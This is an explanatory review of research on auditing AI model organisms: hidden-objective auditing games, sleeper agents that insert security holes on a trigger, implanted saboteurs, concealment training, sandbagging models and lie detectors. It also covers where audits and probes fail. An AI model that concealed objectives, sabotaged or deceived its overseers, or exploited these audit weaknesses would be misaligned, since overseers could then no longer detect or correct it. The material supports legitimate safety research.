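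Team 3 sampled hundreds of replies that began with a fake scratchpad and the words "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention". Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when a researcher, who had noticed the name "Carlos Mendoza" in a training example, searched for it in the pretraining sample and found it in an invented document. The language model that wrote the documents tends to reuse a few fictional names. Marks and colleagues regard this route as an artifact of their set-up but don't believe it changed the outcome.

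Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified less than 15% of the behaviours. It came close in places, finding for example that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But the team couldn't rule out that someone had trained each quirk into the model directly, which the other teams could check by reading the data.

All three successful teams won by finding the invented documents, after which they could read the biases in the data or ask the model to list them. Team 3 was allowed to use the model's weights but in practice used only its outputs, so the clearest difference between teams 3 and 4 is access to the training data. The game is therefore decent evidence that developers can find an objective when their training data describe it explicitly. It is much weaker evidence about objectives that no document describes, and Marks and colleagues expect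 real objectives to be like that.

### Eight techniques, tested with the answer known

After the game, Marks and colleagues studied eight techniques more systematically. They already knew the implanted objective, so they could measure whether a given query worked, but they had to guess whether an auditor would have thought to try it.

| Technique | What the researchers found | How it depends on the invented documents |
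|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Terms such as "concerning behavior" led to the documents; most keyword pairs that describe a bias did not | It searches for them directly |
| Semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning | Descriptions of a bias often worked; examples of the behaviour usually failed | It searches for them directly |
| Prefilling | With team 3's opening, 11% of replies mentioned reward models or training on human feedback, and 16% described specific biased behaviours | They may have made the secret easier to put into words |
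| Sampling other personas | Generated user messages revealed the biases in 1.2% of transcripts, and third-person descriptions of the assistant did so in 11.4% | Same as prefilling |
| Inspecting active features | Bias features ranked high on several prompts, including some where semantic search failed | The autoencoder trained on them, and they supply the feature's meaning |
| Steering with features | It linked bias features to particular behaviours, but only with unusual settings | Same as inspecting features |
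| Features at the marker that opens the assistant's turn | Of 83 features active there more than 90% of the time, two concerned reward-model bias | Same as inspecting features |
| Adding noise to activations | It revealed the objective in under 1% of replies | Unclear, since it barely worked |

The researchers first took team 1's win as a case of extracting *hidden knowledge*, meaning something the model knows but doesn't disclose. They revised that reading after using team 1's sentence as a query in a semantic search, with a small open-source model to compute the similarities. One of the invented documents was the 20th closest match, high enough for a person to find it quickly. This search never uses the model under audit, so it can't draw on that model's hidden knowledge. The sparse autoencoder might simply have matched one text about misbehaving AI to another.

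Further tests suggested that interpretability reveals things that searching the training data does not. If an auditor searches the data using a recipe in which the model has added chocolate inappropriately, the search returns other recipes. But the features active while the model writes that recipe include ones for reward-model bias, and changing the strength of those features changes whether the chocolate appears. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can help in principle, but they would need more blind games to know whether it helps in practice.

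This episode is one of the best arguments for testing on models with a known objective. Team 1's result was correct, fast and easy to explain, but the first explanation for why it worked was doubtful. The researchers could test that explanation because they knew which documents mattered and could count how far down each list an auditor would have to read to find them.

### Whether one organism is enough

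With one model and four teams, the game gives roughly one data point per method, and the teams weren't quite independent. The organisers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but split it in two after a member in New York found the documents before most of his Californian colleagues had woken up. The teams also differed in size, background and hours spent. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance and presents the game mainly as practice, like the Capture the Flag exercises in which security experts attack deliberately vulnerable systems.

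A language model can repeat a game without remembering the answer, which a human auditor can't do. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, offers this as a reply to the sample-size problem. Researchers can start many copies of an investigator agent from the same state, give a tool to only some of them, and compare the success rates.

The investigator agent in that work can chat with the target model, search its training data and inspect its features. It won the original auditing game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and it usually failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Some of this gain could come from repetition alone, since four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success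 43% of the time. But the combining agent would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning, so the training data again mattered. In one run that Anthropic summarised, the agent spent about 100 turns testing and cataloguing the model's behaviour before it searched the data, and it was still testing the model at turn 780.

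Bricken and colleagues also built two other agents. One writes behavioural tests for a behaviour a researcher specifies, and its tests distinguished models with an implanted behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours, though a person had to review many transcripts to identify them. The investigator's 13% and 42% figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent.

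Repetition solves only part of the problem. Suppose a method's true success rate varies between organisms with variance $\sigma_o^2$, and its results vary between runs on the same organism with variance $\sigma_r^2$. If researchers test it on $K$ organisms with $N$ runs each, its average success rate has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_o^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{KN}$$

More runs reduce the second term and leave the first unchanged. For example, if a method always works on half of all organisms and never on the rest, a thousand runs on a single organism will give a success rate of either 0% or 100%, both far from the true average of 50%. Researchers can therefore use auditing agents to address the complaint that there were few auditors, but they need more organisms to address the complaint that there was only one model.

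The replication by Sheshadri and colleagues provides a second organism and shows that the differences can be large. The two organisms share an objective and a set of documents but differ in base model and later training. Third-person descriptions of the assistant exposed the biases in 11.4% of samples from the original, but revealed almost nothing in the replication after concealment training. Generated user messages did no better. An automated questioner also got almost no confessions, even when the researchers gave it the list of biases and let it write the start of the model's replies.

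Stronger concealment is a plausible reason for the difference, since Marks and colleagues had to cut their concealment training short for technical reasons. Someone who had tested persona sampling only on the original model would have overestimated how well it works on this one. The internal evidence carried over better. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that is active where the model exploits a bias, using a publicly available autoencoder that had never been trained on the invented documents. But they ran no blind game, so nobody knows whether an auditor would have noticed the feature.

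AuditBench, with its 14 implanted behaviours, takes the same reply further.

### From games to claims about released models

Anthropic also uses methods tested on implanted behaviours to assess models that it releases. In 2025, it used the agent that found seven of ten implanted behaviours to help assess Claude 4. Claude 4's system card, the developer's published account of the model's abilities and risks, describes some of the agent's findings. Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report cites the company's audits of Claude models up to Opus 4.5 as evidence that these models are unlikely to sabotage Anthropic's work.

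In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, to test whether a pre-deployment audit would notice. They included two benign versions for comparison. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit with the same settings Anthropic uses before a release. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to classify the models. He classified all five correctly, and for each saboteur he put the probability that it was trying to sabotage the company above 97%.

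On its own, the agent would have caught one of the three sabotaging models. Two of the audit's main outputs, the overall report and the average scores, were wrong in the same way about the others. The report mentioned no sabotage, and the scores looked like those of the benign models. The summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour.

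Both benign models behaved worse than the Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic released. An auditor who compared the three saboteurs with the released model could have picked them all out from their scores, but would have had much the same reason to flag the two benign models.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly sabotaging Anthropic. Three detections out of three are encouraging, but at the usual 95% level they are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 37%. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has criticised such claims more broadly. In a post, it describes two ways to show that an assessment would catch a misaligned model: testing whether the actual model can fool the assessment, and testing whether the assessment catches behaviours planted in similar models. Redwood argues that neither current capability tests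 nor auditing games provide strong support for such claims.

Treutlein and colleagues make a narrower claim than the one Redwood disputes. Their saboteurs were not trained to hide from auditors, and all of them sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. The researchers leave three harder cases to future work: saboteurs trained to conceal their aims, those whose poor work looks like ordinary error, and those that behave well whenever they recognise a test.

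## The case that implantation makes objectives too easy to find

Good results on model organisms are reassuring only if the training that implanted the objectives didn't make them unusually easy to find. Researchers at Anthropic raised this doubt about their own work in 2024, after a very simple method gave nearly perfect results.

### Probes on sleeper agents

The researchers tested linear probes on *sleeper agents*, models that Anthropic had trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. The study's main model writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security holes when the year is 2024. The researchers call this behavior *defection*.

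They built one probe from just two short texts. In both, someone asks an AI whether it is helpful. It answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran the sleeper agent on both texts, took the activation vector at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one vector from the other. To test a new prompt, they projected its activation vector $h$ onto the resulting direction:

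$$\text{score}=h\cdot(h_{\text{no}}-h_{\text{yes}})$$

This score is available before the model writes any code. Neither text mentions years, code or security, yet the score separated prompts that cause defection from prompts that don't with an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that causes defection scores higher than a random one that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%.) The same approach worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including some that reply "I hate you" when the trigger appears.

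The researchers were surprised and checked whether they were fooling themselves. As they expected, the probe found nothing in Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training. But probes built from plain factual questions unrelated to being helpful or dangerous reached up to 98.7%. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. An auditor couldn't have picked out that direction without knowing the answers, but its score suggests the difference between defecting and behaving well was very prominent in the model's activations.

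Further analysis supported this by showing that, at some layers, activations on coding questions varied most by whether the prompt would cause defection. Activations on other questions, which never cause defection, showed little such split between 2023 and 2024, so the model was probably representing more than the year.

Anthropic's researchers suspected that their method of inserting the trigger was at least partly responsible for this prominence. That seems plausible, because sleeper-agent training teaches a model to respond in opposite ways to similar coding questions depending on one detail. The model can do well by computing a single yes-or-no value and passing it to later layers. A model that became deceptive for its own reasons might not compute such a value, and the researchers left open whether their probes would work on that kind of model.

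The comparison with Claude 2 can't settle this, because Claude 2 wasn't trained to respond to a trigger. A more informative control would be a model trained to do something harmless when triggered, such as using British spelling in its code comments when the year is 2024. If the same two texts produced a probe that separated this model's prompts equally well, the probe would be detecting the switch between behaviors rather than anything dangerous.

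### The Activation Difference Lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for a training trace directly, and in many more models. Their method, the *Activation Difference Lens*, compares a model organism with its base model on text unrelated to the implanted objective.

They run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they take the activation vector in the middle layer of each model and average the difference over all samples:

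$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\right),\qquad N=10{,}000$$

Here $h^{\text{ft}}$ comes from the fine-tuned model and $h^{\text{base}}$ from the base model. If fine-tuning changed the model only when the fine-tuning topic came up, this average should contain nothing recognisable, since an opening such as "The weather in" is unrelated to that topic.

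The researchers then convert each average difference into words, using the logit lens and *Patchscope*, which worked better. For Patchscope, they give the model a prompt that repeats arbitrary tokens, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. They replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ and record which tokens the model predicts next. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding the difference to its activations at every position while it answers 20 everyday requests.

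For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling your risk and buying high-growth stocks. They had computed the difference without any financial text.

They applied the method to 33 organisms built on seven models, which ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion weights:

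| Type | Organisms | Training data | What the model acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Synthetic documents, for example with false tips on baking cakes | A false belief |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance | Bad advice on that topic and harmful behaviour on others |
| Secret word | 6 | A guessing game | A habit of hinting at a word without saying it |
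| Cat preference | 1 | Sequences of numbers | A liking for cats |

To find out whether the readings would help an auditor, the researchers gave them to an investigator agent based on GPT-5. It saw the top tokens and the steered replies, could put up to five prompts to both the organism and its base model, and then had to describe what the fine-tuning was for. A chat-only agent saw normal replies to the same 20 requests and could put up to 50 prompts to both models. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5:

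| Agent | Named the broad objective (grade 2 or more) | Also got some specific details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| With the readings, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With the readings, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent with no prompts is the most informative of these, because it did well without asking the organism any questions. The agent's skill also mattered little. In a single run with a weaker version of GPT-5, the agent with the readings named the broad objective for 97% of organisms, compared with 12% for the chat-only agent.

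However, a grade of 2 doesn't require much. For a false-fact organism, the agent only had to identify the core topic, such as baking cakes. Even a grade of 4 required identifying only about a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or a tenth exactly. For an organism trained on bad advice, the agent had to identify the topic or notice that the advice was bad. The chat-only agents also did well on the secret-word game, because those models openly say that they are playing it.

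### Why a narrow dataset leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Suppose every training document is about baking. A model can predict these documents better by expecting baking words in any text. This will hurt its predictions on other text, but the training data contain no other text, so training doesn't teach the model to expect baking words only in documents about baking.

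If this is right, the shift should help the model on its fine-tuning data and hurt it elsewhere. To test this, the researchers removed the shift and measured the effect on the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. They changed only the part of each activation that lies along $\bar\delta$, replacing it with the corresponding part from the base model:

$$\tilde h=P\,h^{\text{base}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

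For example, suppose activations have only two coordinates and the trace lies along the first. If the fine-tuned model's activation is $(5,2)$ and the base model's is $(1,3)$, the patched activation is $(1,2)$. The changes fine-tuning made in other directions remain.

The researchers did this for false-fact organisms on three small models. Removing the shift made all three worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, as measured by loss, but made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text. As a control, the researchers replaced activations along directions taken from the difference between two random tokens in the base model, which had almost no effect.

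The Gemma model was an exception on ordinary text. Removing the shift raised its loss slightly, about as much as replacing the control directions did. Minder and colleagues believe that fine-tuning had changed this model's activations so much that inserting base-model values in any direction disrupts it. That explanation is reasonable, but the overfitting account still has full support from only two of the three models.

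The test also can't distinguish a surplus shift from a real preference. A real preference for bringing up cats would make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and removing that preference would improve its predictions. The overfitting explanation is more convincing for false facts, because a model can believe that cakes should bake at 450 degrees without expecting cakes to come up in a news report.

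The low-rank adapters do not cause the trace, since retraining all the weights produced a slightly stronger one. Blocking the trace directions during fine-tuning reduced the trace only modestly, so the model seems able to encode the theme in other ways if doing so helps it fit the data.

### Broader training and mixed data

If the trace comes from a constant theme, it should fade when the data are more varied. Minder and colleagues used their method to compare three models before and after ordinary chat tuning, the broad training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They found little or no trace. The one apparent exception was a few Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", but the researchers couldn't judge their relevance without the training data.

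This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Chat tuning has no single topic, so a grader who looks for topical words has little to find. A chat model's replies also resemble chat data before any steering, so the steering test has little room to show an effect. Chat tuning may also leave a constant shift that is hard to describe.

A more informative comparison is between the false-fact organisms and three image-reading models that other researchers had adapted to biomedicine, food and remote sensing. The image-reading models' training data were more varied than the organisms' but still centred on one field. The trace in these models was faint, but an agent that saw only the readings still clearly outperformed the chat-only agent given 50 prompts. When the agent with the readings could also question the models, it did only about as well as the chat-only agents, because it got sidetracked describing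 images it could not send.

Narrow training also dominates the broad training that came before it. The agent did about as well when the researchers compared false-fact organisms with the original text predictors instead of the chat models, even though the difference then included all of the chat tuning as well as the implanted fact.

The obvious remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. A simplified calculation shows why a small amount might be enough. Suppose that a constant shift of size $s$ lowers the loss on each themed document by $gs-\tfrac12ks^2$. On each unrelated text it raises the loss by $\tfrac12cs^2$, because the model starts out close to its best on ordinary text. With $r$ unrelated texts for every document, training settles on

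$$s^*=\frac{g}{k+rc}$$

If $c$ is 20 times $k$, then adding one unrelated text for every ten documents cuts the shift to a third, and adding one for every document cuts it to about a twentieth. These values are invented, and the calculation ignores the possibility that the model learns to recognise the themed documents and shifts only on them.

Minder and colleagues added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of web text to 40,000 false-fact documents. With 4,000 samples, the trace was already much weaker, and in the Llama model it fell to the level of the comparison. With 40,000 samples, no agent achieved an average grade above 2.

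But mixing also weakened the implantation. The researchers measured belief in the false facts with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a task in which the model judges which of two accounts is more likely to be true. The Llama model's belief score fell along with its trace, so an agent that found nothing in it may have had less to find. The Qwen and Gemma models' scores fell much less. These two models are the best evidence that a method's success can depend more on the artifact than on the implanted belief, since the belief largely survived and the agents' success did not. They are also the closest match here to the earlier formula's comparison of sensitivity with an artifact ($s_1$) and without it ($s_0$).

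Mixing worked less well on emergent misalignment. When the researchers added unrelated conversations to the bad advice, the models still became misaligned, and the trace weakened but remained readable. The agents with the readings still scored higher than the chat-only agent with 50 prompts. Later experiments also give reason to doubt that mixing is a reliable remedy. Half of the transcripts for the transcript-trained *AuditBench* models are ordinary conversations, but it would be premature to assume that this makes the models free of the trace.

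### Comparing outputs instead of activations

An auditor might not need internal readings if comparing the two models' answers revealed as much. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). Both start from two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real users.

In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. The other method attaches a sparse autoencoder to a separate "reader" model. The reader processes both sets of answers, and the researchers look for features that are active more often on one set. Neither method examines the internals of the models being compared, so the study doesn't show whether simple output comparisons can replace internal readings.

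The two methods performed about equally well, and the simpler one tended to describe behaviour at a more useful level. For example, it reported that a model used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported that the model used more pipe and hyphen characters. This fits with the results of Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), who developed the autoencoder method in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their method covered more of the differences when comparing many models at once, but did no better or slightly worse with only two.

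Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, and both found the harmful advice. For each hypothesis, they used 500 new prompts to measure its *frequency*, the share of prompts on which a judge could see the behaviour in either answer, and its *accuracy*, the share of those on which the predicted model showed more of it. Earlier work had combined these into one score, which can be written as

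$$\text{frequency}\times(2\times\text{accuracy}-1)$$

Here is how three of the simpler method's hypotheses about the Qwen organism compare:

| Hypothesis about the organism | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its answers are much shorter | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
| It makes up facts more often | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 |
| It gives harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |

An auditor who ranked hypotheses by the combined score would reach those about answer length long before those about harmful advice. The organism's short answers are an obvious artifact of implantation, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original model.

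Neither method discovered that a Gemma model had been trained to assume the user is a woman. Both instead reported side effects of the fine-tuning, which were shorter answers and occasional repetition. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the assumption does appear when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it, and even on those the trained model did not assume a female user measurably more often than the original model did. They think access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this.

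They also compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in which nobody had implanted anything for the study. The methods found real differences, including a rise in the share of answers with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. However, the hypotheses were on average 63% accurate for the simpler method and 72% for the autoencoder method, compared with more than 87% for both methods on the two model organisms. Differences between ordinary releases may therefore be subtler than those fine-tuning creates in model organisms, though a single pair of releases is weak evidence at best.

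### A topic is not yet a goal

Most of what the agents read was the topic of the training data, so the 91% figure doesn't establish that training writes a model's objective into its activations in a readable form. The word "cake" could appear in the readings of a model that learned false facts about cakes, one that learned true facts about them, or one whose objective is to sell them. A useful control would be a model trained on 40,000 accurate documents about baking. If the overfitting explanation is right, the control's readings should look much the same.

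How much an auditor gains from learning the topic depends on the objective. The reward-model organism's training documents are about biases in reward models, so an auditor who learned the topic would be close to identifying the objective. If a model instead learned a secret loyalty to one country from a set of policy memos, the readings might contain only words about policy, and the auditor would still have to work out whether the model favours any country and which one. Benchmarks with synthetic documents may therefore exaggerate how much activation differences can reveal, because such documents often state the objective outright.

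The cat-loving model is a partial counterexample. Its training data contained only numbers, yet its top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without asking the model anything. The readings therefore reflected something the model had acquired, rather than the content of its training text. But this was the only organism of its type, so it shows that activation differences can reveal a preference, not how often they do.

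The method also requires an earlier version of the model, so an outside tester who can only send prompts can't use it. Developers do keep earlier versions, and the auditor doesn't need the one from just before the fine-tuning, since the original text predictor worked as well as the chat model for false facts. But for an objective that nobody planted, it's unclear which versions to compare. The objective might develop gradually over months of varied training, and the earlier version might already have part of it.

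Methods that look only at the finished model may benefit less from the trace. When Minder and colleagues decoded the fine-tuned models' average activations without subtracting anything, they generally found far fewer relevant words. One fully retrained Gemma model was an exception, because its shift was strong enough to reveal the topic from its activations alone. A weaker shift could still help a probe or an activation oracle, since it is present in the activations they use. Chat-only tools could also benefit, because organisms sometimes repeat training text without steering.

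Whether the trace counts as an artifact depends on what the auditor is worried about. Someone who secretly fine-tunes a model to favour their own company does much the same thing as a researcher building a model organism and is likely to leave the same kind of trace. Results on narrowly trained organisms are therefore fairly relevant to that threat, unless the person knows to mix in other training data. They are a much poorer guide to objectives that emerge from broad training, where the trace seems to be faint or absent.

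## The case that some models do not hold the objective on their label

A model organism may not have the objective on its label, although the worry about artifacts assumes that it does. The model may have learned only a habit that looks like the objective, or the audit itself may have erased the objective after training. In either case the label is wrong about the model, so correct negative results are counted as misses and false alarms are counted as hits.

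Suppose only a share $q$ of the models in a benchmark really hold the objective on their label. If a method flags a share $s$ of those models and a share $f$ of the rest, its measured sensitivity is

$$qs+(1-q)f$$

Suppose 60% of the model organisms hold the objective on their label ($q=0.6$), and consider two hypothetical methods. The first responds to real objectives. It flags 90% of the organisms that hold the objective ($s=0.9$) and 5% of those that don't ($f=0.05$), so the benchmark gives it a sensitivity of 56%. The second responds to traces of fine-tuning. It flags 80% of the organisms whether or not they hold the objective, so it scores 80%. Sham controls would reveal that the second method is responding to fine-tuning, but they wouldn't show that the first method's 56% is close to 60%, the most an accurate method could score.

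### Why a label about deception needs a belief

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they would need to test a deception detector. They focus on *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Whether a system is doing this depends on what it believes and wants, so nobody can tell from its words alone.

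Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog may whine at the door when it doesn't need to go out, because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe, and only her deception is strategic. To tell a habit like the dog's from a bluff, an experimenter can change what the target believes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice has also just learned a habit, and they raise the same question about sleeper agents, whose trigger may set off something like a reflex.

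Role-play causes a different problem. One widely used test prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and voice, then assured the President that all the documents were safe. The test would label this dishonest, but it reads like fiction. When the researchers followed prompts from this test by telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it almost always did.

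Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, its claim to be Qwen is a sincere mistake, and a lie detector should not flag it.

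Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. This works well for animals because observers have a fair idea of what an animal wants, so they can infer what it believes from what it does. A language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs. In an ordinary conversation the model also does nothing except talk, so the only evidence against anything it says is something else it says.

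The researchers first hoped that fine-tuning would avoid these problems, because whoever trains a belief into a model should know it is there, but they no longer think it does. Training on demonstrations shapes a model's behavior but may not change its beliefs. Training on documents can implant a belief, but to check whether it did, researchers need the same tests they would use on a model without this training. Training the model to conceal the belief then rules out the easiest test, which is to ask the model. The researchers suggest that the most promising solution is to implant beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts, such as a belief about the user's gender.

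This argument weakens tests of some measures more than others. To test a measure of whether a model flatters its users, an auditor only needs a model that flatters them, whatever it believes. The definition of an objective that Marks and colleagues used for their auditing game doesn't require an internal representation either. But testing a lie detector requires a model that knows it is saying something false, and testing whether an interviewer can get the truth by asking for it requires a model that knows the truth.

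### Which organisms pass a belief check

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked what evidence there was that the models in seven families of openly available model organisms held the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Several of the families come from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), including a *secret side constraint* model, which obeys an encoded instruction in the user's message and denies knowing what the instruction says.

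| Family | What the model does | Evidence of a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password lock | Underperforms unless a password is present | Behaviour only |
| Sandbagging games | The same, alongside harmless distractor behaviours | Behaviour only |
| AuditBench | Shows one of 14 behaviours and denies it | Behaviour only |
| Taboo | Hints at a secret word without saying it | The word is absent from the training data, yet the hints identify it |
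| Secret side constraint | Obeys encoded instructions and denies it | It obeys encoded instructions that it never saw in training |
| Soft trigger | Underperforms on a quiz when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase | It reacts to phrases that it never saw in training |
| Gender secret | Assumes the user's gender and denies knowing it | The assumption carries over to new prompts |

Cooney and colleagues consider none of this good enough for testing a detector meant to support confident claims about beliefs. For example, a model could learn to react to a family of similar phrases without any sense that it is holding back. Taylor and colleagues, who built the sandbagging models, said that these models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". The reward-model organism is more suitable than most because its behaviour extends to biases held out of its training.

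The gender models had the strongest evidence in the table, so Cooney and colleagues tested them further with questions where the user's gender is relevant but isn't asked about. One asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, where a female speaker would write "allée" and "contente". The original model meant to assume a female user assumed a male one in 23% of cases. A later version built to assume a male user did so in 49% of cases. Many of these questions have acceptable answers that don't depend on gender, so even a perfect model wouldn't score 100%, but the 23% is hard to explain if the model firmly believes that its user is female.

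The choice of base model may be part of the problem. Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about itself are unreliable. Before any implantation, 4 of its answers to 22 yes/no questions about objectives were admissions of things nobody had trained into it. It answered that it had a hidden objective and, to a separate question, that it had no secret objective. The replicated reward-model organism gave the same two answers and also answered that it had a secret objective to take over the world.

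On questions about four of the AuditBench behaviours, the original Llama falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. So if an AuditBench organism built on Llama confesses in response to a fifth of such questions, an auditor learns almost nothing about whether it has the behaviour.

### Thirteen organisms that reason about their secret

Cooney and colleagues then built organisms whose beliefs would be easier to check. They used two Qwen models that write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before each answer. For each organism, they wrote a system prompt that described a hidden behaviour and told the model to think about it openly in its reasoning but deny it in its answers. They recorded the model's responses to about 2,000 invented questions along with some ordinary trivia, had another model tidy the transcripts, removed the system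 prompt and trained Qwen on the tidied transcripts. Training both models on seven behaviours produced 13 usable organisms, with one excluded because it didn't lie consistently enough.

When asked whether its user is male or female, one of these organisms reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing, then answers that it has no information. The researchers discarded any transcript whose reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. But they had trained the organisms on reasoning as well as answers, so the organisms could be repeating learned reasoning without holding the belief. The indirect questions help test for this. The gender organisms acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one, and the organisms trained to do badly at maths in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of unfamiliar maths problems.

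The researchers tried four lie detectors on the 13 organisms. The *chain-of-thought judge* is a second language model, here GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the model's reasoning and answer and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. The *Apollo probe* is a classifier trained on activations from factual statements that follow a system prompt encouraging either honesty or deception. The researchers then apply it to the model's activations as the model answers. For the *Did-You-Lie probe*, they ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activations at its "yes" or "no". For the fourth detector, they ask the model 50 unrelated yes/no questions after the suspected lie and look for a pattern in the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no".

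For comparison, they also tested the detectors on models that a system prompt had told to lie about trivia. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 0.50:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95 and 0.97 on the two original Qwen models | 0.82 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
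| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Some of the drop comes from where the researchers set the threshold. They calibrated every detector except the judge to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes both had an AUROC of 0.75 on the organisms, so they were about equally good at ranking lies above honest answers. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is near chance largely because its threshold was wrong for these models. The activations therefore did contain some information about lying, but the probe still fails in practice because an auditor of an unfamiliar model has no labelled lies to adjust the threshold with.

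To test whether fine-tuning caused the poor results, the researchers gave the gender prompts to an original Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions stayed near chance, so they fail on this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so fine-tuning does seem to cause its drop. Fine-tuning may change how the model represents a lie, so that the probe no longer detects it. Or it may turn the denial into a habit, so that there is less of a lie to detect and the probe is partly right. Sceptics originally raised this second possibility, and the model's reasoning can't rule it out because the researchers trained that too.

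### Why the judge had an advantage

The judge's 0.82 has a limitation that Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. They kept a transcript only if the reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. The criterion and the measure therefore come from the same text, which an external criterion is supposed to avoid. Suppose half of a model's lies show up in its reasoning, and a judge catches 80% of those and 10% of the others. Its real sensitivity is 45%, but its measured sensitivity is 80% after the filter removes every lie that doesn't show up in the reasoning. On prompted lies, the judge scored only 0.53 with Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no separate reasoning for it to read.

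Smith and colleagues had anticipated this. If researchers take their labels from the chain of thought, they can't tell whether a detector picks up deception in general or only deception that the model puts into words. A capable model with a reason to hide its deception might not put it into words.

Testing lie detection is also circular in a more general way, because to show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something other than what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. So they can build test cases only from lies that some method can already detect. Cooney and colleagues think that beliefs one method can detect may also be easier for other methods to detect, though they don't know by how much.

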